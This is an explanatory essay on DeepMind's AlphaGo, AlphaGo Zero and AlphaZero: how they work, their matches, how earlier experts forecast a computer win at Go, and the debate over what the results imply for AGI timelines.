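# AlphaGo and AlphaZero as Evidence About AI Timelines

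## What did DeepMind's Go programs do, and how did they work?

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, developed it. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, learned Go without studying any human play and beat every earlier version. AlphaZero followed the same year and used nearly the same method to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

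People who worry about the risks of advanced AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have argued over these results as evidence about timelines and takeoff speed. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, such as a 10% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within forty. AGI is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that humans do. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. These are separate questions, so a person can expect AGI late in the century and still expect it to leave humans behind within days of arriving. Go seemed relevant to timelines because a program beat top professionals earlier than many specialists had predicted, and to takeoff speed because AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to better-than-champion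 play in a day and a half.

### The game, and why chess methods failed at it

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player who fills the last empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones captures the group and takes it off the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls the larger area wins. White gets extra points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. In AlphaGo's matches the komi was 7.5, and the half point rules out a draw.

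Go involves no chance or hidden information, so in principle a computer could find the best move by following every line of play to the end of the game. The number of lines is roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the length of a game in moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and b as about 250 and d as about 150 for Go. That makes about 10^123 lines in chess and 10^360 in Go, both too many for any computer to search.

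Chess programs got around this difficulty by looking only a limited number of moves ahead. They scored the positions they reached with a formula that gave points for things like a queen or a sheltered king, and they skipped any branch that provably could not change the choice of move, which is called alpha-beta pruning. IBM's Deep Blue used this method to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The method depends on a good scoring formula, and nobody could write one for Go. Every stone is worth the same, and whether a group of stones survives can depend on a fight elsewhere on the board that has not started yet. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, says that Go programs had to learn their knowledge because no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked. The lack of a formula probably mattered more than the size of the game, since chess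 is also far too large to search exhaustively.

From 2006 on, Go programs could judge a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counting who won. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores the results of these playouts in a tree of positions. It then uses most of its further playouts on the moves that have looked best so far, and a few on moves it has hardly tried. Programs of this kind reached strong amateur level, but the best of them, Crazy Stone, still needed a head start of several stones to compete with professionals, according to *AlphaGo is born* (2016), a blog post on the *Nature* paper.

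### Ranks and ratings

Go players measure strength in kyu and dan. Kyu ranks are for learners and count down to 1 kyu as a player improves. Amateur dan ranks then count up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. When two amateurs of different rank meet, the weaker one usually starts with about one extra stone on the board for each rank of difference, so players also measure gaps in strength in "stones".

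For comparing programs DeepMind used the finer Elo scale, which comes from chess. If players A and B have the ratings Ra and Rb, then A's expected score in a game against B is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb - Ra)/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 230 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(-0.575)), which is 0.79, so the stronger player wins about 79% of games. Silver and colleagues equate this gap with roughly one amateur dan on KGS, an online Go server. (Their methods section prints the formula with the number e where the 10 should be, which would turn 230 points into 64%. The 79% is correct only with base 10.)

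Ratings measure only relative strength, so DeepMind anchored the scale to the published rating of Fan Hui, the European champion, which was 2,908. On that scale, Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and Pachi, the strongest open-source program, 1,298. At those ratings, Crazy Stone would have won about one game in 280 against Fan Hui, who was only a 2-dan professional.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. A policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability, so that the search can ignore most moves. A value network takes a position and estimates who will win as a single number, which the search uses in place of the scoring formula that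 nobody had managed to write. DeepMind built these networks in stages.

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network to imitate human players, using almost 30 million positions from KGS games between strong amateurs. Training raised the probability the network gave to the move the human had played. On positions held back from training, the network picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, up from 44.4% for the best earlier program. DeepMind also trained a much cruder policy for the playouts, which picked the human's move only 24.2% of the time but took two microseconds per move, compared with three milliseconds for the full network.

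DeepMind next trained a copy of the policy network through self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. Learning from rewards like this, instead of from examples, is called reinforcement learning. After one day and about 1.3 million games, the refined network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations for every move, even though the network didn't look any moves ahead.

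The value network was harder to train. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised them. Its error was 0.37 on new positions, about twice the 0.19 on positions it had trained on. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so a few hundred positions from one game carry little more information than one. DeepMind therefore generated over 30 million separate games by self-play and took one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on the training set. A single evaluation by this network was then nearly as accurate as a batch of playouts by the refined policy network, and used a 15,000th of the computation.

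During a game, MCTS brought these parts together. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P/(1 + N).

Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that passed through the move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of visits so far. For a move that the policy network rates at 40%, P/(1 + N) is 0.4 before the first visit and 0.04 after nine. The search therefore follows the policy network early on and the simulation results later. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's evaluation with the result of a quick playout. It then uses that average to update Q for every move on the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

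DeepMind measured what each part of the program contributed by removing it. The full program on a single machine had a rating of 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,177 without playouts and to 2,416 without the value network. The policy network alone, with no search, reached 1,517. When combined with the policy network and search, either playouts or the value network was enough to beat Crazy Stone, but using both raised the rating by several hundred points.

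In 2015, AlphaGo's search still got its candidate moves from the policy network trained to imitate human games. The network refined through self-play was the stronger player by itself, but AlphaGo played worse with it. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had concentrated on the single best one.

### The matches of 2015 to 2017

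AlphaGo first played other programs and won 494 of 495 games. DeepMind then invited Fan Hui to its London office, where he lost all five formal games between 5 and 9 October 2015. He also played five informal games with much less thinking time and won two, which accounts of the match often leave out. Fan Hui had chosen the playing conditions, and both sides had agreed that only the formal games would count. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before. DeepMind kept the result quiet until the *Nature* paper appeared on 27 January 2016.

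In *AlphaGo*, their announcement that day, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote that the most significant aspect of the work was that AlphaGo had learned by general machine-learning techniques and was not an expert system of hand-written rules. That description of the program was largely accurate, but its networks received a few prepared facts about each position, including whether a "ladder" (a running capture that can cross the whole board) would succeed, and its playout policy relied on small patterns that people had designed.

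Lee Sedol, a ninth-dan professional with 18 international titles, was a far stronger opponent than Fan Hui. He played AlphaGo in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and lost four games to one, winning only the fourth, on 13 March. No other human has beaten AlphaGo in an official game. DeepMind had changed the program in the five months since October. Its networks were larger, and the value network now learned from games that the whole program, including its search, had played against itself over several rounds.

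In January 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 online games it played against leading professionals. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to none. A University of Alberta chronology gives the same score but dates the match to March.

### AlphaGo Zero

The second *Nature* paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017), described AlphaGo Zero, a program simpler than its predecessors in almost every respect. It has one neural network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the value v. The network receives only the black and white stones, the last few positions and whose turn it is, with none of the prepared facts. The search uses no playouts, and the training uses no human games.

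Something had to take the place of the human moves as a target, and DeepMind used the program's own search. Take a position in which the network gives some move a probability of 10%. The program runs 1,600 simulations and finds that the move does well, so that 60% of the visits end up there. The search has corrected the network's first impression, and training now pushes the network's probability for that move towards 60%. DeepMind applied this to every position of every self-play game, and at the same time pushed v towards the actual result of the game. In symbols, the training reduces the quantity

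l = (z - v)² - π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result (+1 for a win, -1 for a loss), π is the distribution of visits from the search, and θ stands for the weights of the network. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network makes for a better search, and the better search supplies better targets for the next round. A further check kept bad rounds from spoiling the data: a new version of the network took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far.

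AlphaGo Zero's learning process needed the rules of Go as a starting point. DeepMind gave the program the exact rules for which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. It also built in the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its meaning.

The program began by playing at random. After three hours of training, it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later dropped some of them for its own variations. It was slow to understand ladders, which human players learn in their first lessons. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had won in Seoul and had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games, it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100 games to 0. DeepMind then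 started again with a larger network and trained it for 40 days on 29 million games. According to Discover magazine, this version overtook AlphaGo Master after 21 days. At the end of training, it beat Master 89 games to 11.

The ratings below come from the 2017 paper, where the programs had five seconds for each move.

| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
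| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 | 60–0 against professionals online, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | no | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | 3,055 | none |

The highest of these ratings may be inflated. Ratings based on games among related programs tend to come out too high, so Silver and colleagues included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human strength. The calculation has no such results for programs rated above AlphaGo Lee. The gaps between programs are more reliable. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master implies 87 wins in 100 games, and it won 89.

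The table also shows that most of the improvement between March 2016 and October 2017 came before DeepMind gave up human data. Master had nearly the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the prepared facts and the playouts. It was already 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and doing without human data added less than a third as much again. DeepMind (2017) credited the new algorithm above all, but a test in the paper suggests that the network design also made a large difference. With the training data held fixed, a newer type of network (a residual network, which passes information around its layers as well as through them) added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added around another 600.

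In a separate comparison, DeepMind trained the same network design on KGS games alone. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player surpassed it in playing strength within 24 hours of training.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero removed the few features of AlphaGo Zero that suited only Go. It predicted an expected result instead of a chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws. It did not use rotations and reflections of the board, since a pawn only moves forward. It also dropped the 55% test and updated a single network continually. DeepMind kept the search settings almost unchanged across games, except for the amount of random exploration, which depended on how many legal moves a game usually has. DeepMind still supplied the rules of each game and trained a separate network for each, so the network trained on chess could not play Go.

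DeepMind first described AlphaZero in a preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), released in December 2017, seven weeks after the AlphaGo Zero paper. The preprint had not been peer reviewed, and VentureBeat reported that the work went through months of revisions before *Science* accepted it. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), appeared in December 2018. It included new training runs and new matches against the champion chess program Stockfish, the champion shogi program Elmo, and the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

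| | Preprint (2017) | *Science* (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Training time for chess | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| Training time for shogi | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Training time for Go | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Time to pass Stockfish at chess | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Time to pass AlphaGo Lee at Go | 8 hours | 30 hours |
| Result against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
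| Result against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% of games won |
| Result against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% of games won |

The largest discrepancy is in Go. According to the preprint's abstract, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. In the *Science* run it needed 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, and the new abstract omits the 24-hour claim. The later run passed AlphaGo Lee in fewer training steps than the earlier one (74,000 rather than 165,000), but each step took about nine times as long. Training time depends heavily on how much hardware runs in parallel (DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games), so it is a poor measure of how hard a game is to learn.

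AlphaZero's margin over Stockfish in chess was smaller in the *Science* paper than in the preprint. In the preprint's match, each program had one minute per move. In the *Science* match, each had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, which is closer to how strong chess programs normally compete. Counting draws as half points, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57% in the second, equivalent to leads of about 100 and 50 Elo points. It also won extra matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a prepared book of openings. The Go result is easier to overinterpret, because AlphaZero's 60 or 61% came against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, and neither paper reports a match against the 40-day version that had beaten Master.

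## How soon had experts expected a program to beat the best Go players?

After AlphaGo's victories, journalists and people at DeepMind often said that the program had arrived about ten years earlier than experts had expected. The Christian Science Monitor's *What AlphaGo’s win could mean* reported that most experts had thought a win over the best human players was a decade or more away. TechRadar's *Why DeepMind's triumph over humanity should both excite and terrify you* put their estimate at five to ten years. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, said experts had thought it was ten years away. Few forecasts from before 2016 are known, and they range from four years to a century.

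### The forecasts of ten years or more

The best-known estimate came from Rémi Coulom, the French programmer who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and devised Monte Carlo tree search. In early 2014 Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a head start of four stones. Alan Levinovitz, covering the event for Wired, asked Coulom when a program would win without a head start. Coulom thought it might take ten years, but added that he did not like making predictions.

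Levinovitz's article came out on 12 May 2014, and the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014) called it thorough. Levinovitz suspected that even ten years was too optimistic, because Go programs had made little progress in the previous year. He also cited Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sydney, who had found that players' moves become easier to predict as their skill rises, but that the pattern reverses near professional level. Levinovitz thought this might mean that programs would get stuck between amateur and professional play.

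Coulom's guess lost its hedges when others repeated it. In a summary of the Wired article, Big Think wrote that experts predicted at least ten more years of human dominance, although the estimate came from one programmer who had said "maybe." Big Think also misreported Harré's finding, writing that professionals' moves become less predictable as a game goes on, when Harré had compared players of different strength.

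Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the New York Times suggested that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat the best Go players, as Wei recalls in *Notch one more for computers*. Some researchers had claimed that it would never happen. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, suggested about ten years. Coulom later gave a similar estimate, but Hsu gave his in 2007, so his date was almost exactly right. He was wrong about the method, however. He favoured the alpha-beta search that had worked for chess and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant role, but AlphaGo won using Monte Carlo tree search.

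A second ten-year figure appears in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which many people concerned about AI risk had read. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, included Go in a table of how well computers played various games. The Zen series of programs had reached 6 dan in fast games by 2012, and Go programs had been gaining about one dan a year. He wrote that if this rate continued, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. He did not say how likely he thought the rate was to continue. It is also unclear whether the decade starts with the 2012 data, which gives 2022, or with the book's publication, which gives 2024.

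### The shorter forecasts

Other people had expected the win sooner. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, collected their views in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), an essay published on 8 March, the day before the match in Seoul. The earliest forecast in it came from Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer. In 2011 Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years, in 2015. Brundage scores this as one year off. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates superhuman play to about May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, which would put Yamashita two years off.

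Yamashita was also somewhat lucky. The programs' KGS ranks rose more slowly after he made his calculation, and Brundage accepts that anyone who repeated it in 2015 would probably have predicted a later date.

At a 2015 conference, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would be before a superhuman Go program existed. Bowling said five years at most, or no later than 2020, but didn't say which year he thought most likely.

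Alex Champandard said that people at a meeting of game-AI experts, about a year before the AlphaGo news, generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Google already owned DeepMind at the time of the meeting. The view he reported did not include a date.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1997 | Program beats humans at Go | 2097 or later |
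| Hsu | 2007 | Program beats the best players | about 2017 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Superhuman play | 2015 |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Program beats the world champion, if gains continue at one dan a year | 2022 to 2024 |
| Coulom | 2014 | Program beats a professional without a handicap | about 2024 |
| Bowling | 2015 | Superhuman play | 2020 at the latest |

The forecasts in the table concern different events, which affects how wrong they were. A program had just played a professional when Levinovitz asked Coulom about a win without a handicap, so Coulom may have meant a win against any professional. AlphaGo managed that in October 2015, about a year and a half after he spoke. If he meant the very best players, it took two years, or three if only the match against Ke Jie counts. In each case he was wrong by at least seven years.

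### What forecasting sites recorded

Metaculus, a website where volunteers put probabilities on future events, has the only numerical record from just before the news about Fan Hui. According to Scott Alexander's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021), its users gave a program a 30% chance of beating a professional before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, and a 90% chance once it had won.

These figures come from a narrower question than Alexander's summary suggests. Adrian's *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), posted on Metaculus on 22 December 2015, covered only 2016 and counted a win against any professional. Forecasters who expected a win in 2017 or 2018 could therefore still give a low probability. The Fan Hui match also took place in October 2015, not in 2016 as Alexander says, so AlphaGo had already beaten a professional when forecasters were giving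 30%, but DeepMind had not yet announced it.

A 30% chance for a single year is a fairly bullish forecast. If the chance stayed at 30% each year, the probability of a win within two years would be 1 - 0.7², or 51%. Someone who put the chance of a win within ten years at 50%, spread evenly with the same chance each year, would have given only about 7% for 2016. The timing surprised the Metaculus crowd, but its forecast is inconsistent with the claim that everyone thought the event was a decade away. The forecast is weaker evidence about the best players, since forecasters could reasonably have expected them to remain unbeaten longer than an ordinary professional.

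The 90% is not evidence of foresight, because DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui on 27 January 2016 and the question stayed open until 1 March. After the announcement, forecasters only had to judge whether that match counted, or whether AlphaGo would win another suitable match by the end of the year. Alexander attributes the remaining doubt to a debate over whether the Fan Hui match had been official enough.

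Scientific American reported that two specialists still expected Lee Sedol to beat AlphaGo after the news of its win over Fan Hui. They were Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team had solved checkers, and David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go. When Aja Huang of DeepMind told other Go programmers about the Fan Hui result, he presented the coming match with Lee as a way to find out whether AlphaGo was stronger than any human.

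Amateur forecasters were somewhat more confident in the program. On 8 March the crowd at Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of beating Lee, and Metaculus gave it 64%. Individual forecasts varied widely. One participant at Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo only 5%, because he doubted that five or six months was long enough to close the gap. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) closed at 98% on 12 March, but AlphaGo already led by two games to none. After those two games, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave Lee a 25% chance, and he won the fourth game.

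### Brundage's case against the "decade early" story

Brundage argued that people were inferring too much from the experts' surprise. He knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts as a group expected from computer Go, so he thought the claim that experts had put the win ten years away was based on a selection of pessimists. Before DeepMind's announcement, he and others had said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic.

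Brundage also thought that the experts' surprise was to be expected. Research on forecasting had found that explicit models usually beat intuitive judgement, and that quantitative forecasts of technology usually beat qualitative ones. A specialist's intuition about Go therefore deserved little weight compared with an extrapolation from past results. He thought the few people who had made such extrapolations had come fairly close, and he doubted that anyone doing so in the years before AlphaGo would have predicted a wait of ten years or more.

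Brundage's first point is sound. A remark made after a tournament is not a survey, though Big Think retold it as if it carried the same weight. But his counterexamples are also a selection. He published them after the news about Fan Hui, and they consist of one private conversation, one report of a meeting and one calculation. They show that experts disagreed, but not what most of them thought.

The evidence that extrapolation beat intuition is weaker than Brundage suggested. Yamashita's extrapolation did well, but Bostrom's, which was also simple, missed by at least five years. Hsu's 2007 judgement came closer than Bostrom's extrapolation, even though Hsu had backed the wrong kind of search. In this small set of forecasts, the choice of which years to extrapolate from mattered at least as much as the decision to extrapolate.

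Brundage's own forecast for the Lee match supports his side better. He took DeepMind's data on how AlphaGo's rating rose with more hardware and extended the curve to the longer thinking time in Seoul. The curve reached about 3,500 Elo points, roughly Lee's level, and he concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. Schaeffer and Fotland, who had far more experience with game programs, picked Lee. But Brundage also considered the improvements DeepMind was making and how confident its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, seemed.

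One can reply to Brundage that the people who were surprised knew the subject best. Coulom had invented the search method that every leading program used and had spent years trying to improve it. Brundage concedes that the result surprised AI experts and that Coulom was hardly ignorant of Go. If Coulom saw no quick route to professional strength, probably no one could have seen one from the work Go programmers were doing in 2014.

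That inference is reasonable about the methods but less reliable about the date, because the date also depends on who works on the problem. In 2014 a small community of programmers did most of the work on Go, many of them alone or in pairs. Coulom may have correctly estimated how long they would have needed without expecting a large company to join them. The experts Champandard described had allowed for the possibility that one would.

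### Surprise and departure from a trend

An event is surprising if people had thought it unlikely. It departs from a trend if a measured quantity, such as a program's rating, is well above the line through earlier measurements. Either can happen without the other. If experts expect progress to stop and it continues at the old rate, they will be surprised even though the trend has held. If a company announces that it is putting a hundred times the usual resources into a problem, performance may rise well above the old trend without surprising anyone.

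The writer Gwern Branwen made a related point in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He wrote that progress with tree-search programs had stalled before AlphaGo, and that in 2021 programs using tree search alone were still far weaker than the human champions. Someone can dismiss AlphaGo by showing that it falls on a line drawn through the earlier programs' ratings, he argued, but the line continued only because somebody found a new method. On this view, the specialists had good reason to be surprised even if AlphaGo was exactly on trend, because nothing guaranteed that the trend would continue.

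Whether AlphaGo was on trend depends on the trend used. Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929 was about 1,570 points below the 3,500 that Brundage used for Lee, or roughly seven dan at 230 points per dan. Bostrom's rate of one dan a year, applied in late 2015, would therefore have put a program level with Lee around 2022. This supports Brundage's doubt that an extrapolation would have given ten years or more, but AlphaGo still came about six years ahead of that projection. AlphaGo was slightly late relative to Yamashita's 2011 trend line.

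In January 2016, after the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, Bostrom said that the technology behind it was very much continuous with the work of the previous several years, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016).

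## Why did some AI risk researchers take the 2016 result as a sign of short timelines?

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote a Facebook post about signs that AGI might be near. He warned that non-professionals take alarm too easily, but wrote that AlphaGo was such a sign, unlike Deep Blue's win over Kasparov or robotic cars. He added that he had already said in private conversation that a neural algorithm performing sharply above the trend at Go would be a warning sign.

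Yudkowsky wrote his post before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, in response to its 5–0 win over a 2-dan professional. He gave no probability or date for AGI in the post, so it is hard to tell how much the news changed his timelines.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky started from three premises:

1. The search methods that work for chess do badly at Go. Human masters learn to play Go by intuition, and they can do this because the learning method of the human cortex (the outer layer of the brain) works well on many kinds of problem.
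2. A neural network has now learned Go, and plays far above the trend for Go programs.
3. A single network architecture had earlier learned to play many different old computer games.

He inferred that artificial learning methods may be starting to generalise, as the cortex does, to problems nobody designed them for. If so, he thought, human intelligence is probably "not that complicated", and current algorithms already touch on foundational parts of it.

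Yudkowsky took the result as evidence about how hard AGI is to build. Human intelligence might depend on hundreds of separate mechanisms, or on a handful that the brain uses over and over. It would be surprising for a fairly standard neural network to acquire a master's feel for Go if there are hundreds, and much less surprising if there are only a handful. Seeing it happen should therefore make someone who was unsure think a handful more likely, and with fewer mechanisms left to discover, AGI should arrive sooner. Yudkowsky did not claim that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would itself produce AGI, and his reasoning works even if the first AGI uses a quite different method.

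He wrote about AlphaGo again in September 2016, saying that its existence still amazed him. He found it terrifying that enough computing power could make such crude training methods work at all.

In the January post he also named a possible next sign, a similar jump in machine programming. He meant AI doing programming tasks that people had considered impossibly difficult for it, not programming at a human level. He took AlphaGo as evidence that new algorithms can produce sudden gains in ability, a claim that matters more for takeoff speed than for timelines.

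### How well the premises matched the evidence

The premise about intuition had support outside the AI risk community. Strong human players have an intuitive sense of the board, and in March 2016 Quanta Magazine credited AlphaGo's developers with "bottling something very like that intuitive sense."

To support the premise about the trend, Yudkowsky wrote that DeepMind's paper put AlphaGo at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. This was a misreading. In the abstract, Silver and colleagues called the win "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away", which describes what people had expected, not a trend in playing strength.

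Different versions of the program also support the premise about intuition and the premise about the trend, which leaves a gap between them. The best evidence that a network had learned intuition was how it played without looking ahead. Yudkowsky quoted the abstract's statement that, without search, the networks played about as well as the best existing tree-search programs. That is impressive, but it is not above the trend. The policy network alone was rated 1,517, some 400 points below Crazy Stone. Only the combination of networks and search was far stronger than earlier programs. Yudkowsky could reply that search was the old part, so the networks account for the improvement, and that human masters also read ahead.

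When Yudkowsky mentioned many computer games, he was referring to DeepMind's earlier work on the Atari console. Silver and Hassabis say in their announcement of AlphaGo that in 2014 their algorithms learned to play dozens of Atari games from the raw pixels on the screen. DeepMind used the same architecture throughout but trained a separate network for each game, so this was evidence that the method was general, but not that any single trained system was.

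Yudkowsky did not explain why he excluded Deep Blue, but his account of Go implies a reason. Deep Blue won through search and a scoring formula people had written for chess, so its success was not evidence of how easily a machine can learn. He gave no reason for excluding robotic cars. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, took him to mean that AlphaGo's methods, regardless of its results, made it a bigger step than Deep Blue or a self-driving car.

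### The objection that the argument proves too much

LessWrong readers discussed the news that week in a thread called *[Link] AlphaGo*. One reader asked how big a deal the result was and what it implied about smarter-than-human AI, and another replied by quoting Yudkowsky's post. The first substantial objection was that his reasoning would also have supported conclusions that turned out to be false.

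The objector applied the argument to earlier programs. When computers beat professionals at checkers and chess, people thought that intelligence was founded on searching through large numbers of combinations, and one could have said that AGI needed only better engineering. Chess programs could not play Go, but Go players have the same kind of cortex as chess players. The same reasoning would have applied when programs using Monte Carlo tree search reached amateur dan level, since professionals have the same kind of cortex as strong amateurs. AGI did not follow soon in either case.

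This objection only partly succeeds. Yudkowsky's argument depended on how AlphaGo got its skill, and neither Deep Blue nor the earlier Go programs had learned to judge positions with a neural network. But the objector had a point about hindsight, because in each period the method that had just succeeded looked like the core of intelligence, and in 2016 that method was neural networks.

TD-Gammon is a harder case for Yudkowsky. Two commenters mentioned this program, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, but neither developed the comparison. It was a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself, and it came close to the best human players. The dice make it hard to search far ahead in backgammon, so judging positions well matters a lot. Someone reasoning from the first two premises could have raised the alarm in 1992, more than twenty years before AlphaGo.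 But they would have had nothing like the Atari result, in which the same design worked on dozens of games.

The objector's own explanation was that AlphaGo used neural networks on a kind of problem they were already known to handle well. Board games are a small part of human thinking, and perhaps people find them fascinating because they are so unlike everyday life. Humans can also learn from a single example, from sparse feedback and in changing surroundings. The objector said that no neural network could do these things without a great deal of task-specific engineering, so nobody yet knew what the foundations of intelligence were.

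### Old techniques and an easy learning problem

Another comment in *[Link] AlphaGo* called the result a big deal for Go but not for AGI. Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search for a decade, and the networks learned in a standard way from a large database of human games. In this commenter's view, DeepMind had mainly contributed scale and speed, and the methods might not extend to problems involving chance or hidden information. The commenter considered AlphaGo a significant step towards AGI if AGI will come from large, fast neural networks, but little progress if it needs some undiscovered "master algorithm".

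Yudkowsky was arguing that intelligence might be simpler than people had feared, so AlphaGo's lack of new techniques damages his case less than it seems to. If familiar methods were enough for Go, that would support him. But the lack of new techniques does create a problem about timing. One participant saw AlphaGo as no more indicative of near-term AI than the 2012 success of neural networks on ImageNet, a contest in recognising the contents of photographs. The same type of network matched images with labels in 2012 and Go positions with moves in AlphaGo. Someone who had already shortened their timeline because of ImageNet would have had less reason to shorten it again.

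RaelwayScot, another participant, thought Go was too easy a learning problem to tell us much. Credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward, is hard in ordinary life because rewards are delayed and noisy and a person sees only part of what is going on. In Go nothing is hidden or random and every game has a clear winner, so AlphaGo's self-play training could reinforce all the winner's moves equally and let the errors average out over many games. RaelwayScot thought AGI would need something more like regret, where a person recognises which decision was the mistake. If there was a simple way to do this, AGI could be "right around the corner", and if not, it could take decades.

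One person replied that the value network partly solves this problem, because the difference between its ratings of the position before and after a move shows how much the move helped. They agreed that credit assignment is much easier in Go than in a more complicated world, but did not think it was trivial. RaelwayScot conceded that "nonexistent" had been hyperbole.

Commenters also disagreed about training data. One concluded from AlphaGo that an AI can now learn to do any human task better than people, given "a sufficient source of training data", but admitted that "sufficient" was a hedge because nobody really knows how much data a given task requires. A sceptic objected that the claim assumes a world that stays the same. In a case like the American economy, data from the 1950s may no longer be relevant, and the faster data goes out of date, the less of it a network can learn from. Go,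 by contrast, has had much the same rules for centuries, and a program can generate as many new games as it needs. A third participant pointed out that automated theorem proving, which also involves search guided by judgement, had no comparable supply of examples.

### The argument from the brain

The most confident defence of short timelines in *[Link] AlphaGo* came from a commenter who drew on neuroscience. The commenter wrote that about 10% of the cortex deals with vision and that the rest of cognition mostly uses the same circuitry, so if artificial networks can match people first at vision and then at Go, they should soon match them at nearly everything. This argument gives a reason, missing from Yudkowsky's post, why success at one task that the cortex learns should predict success at others.

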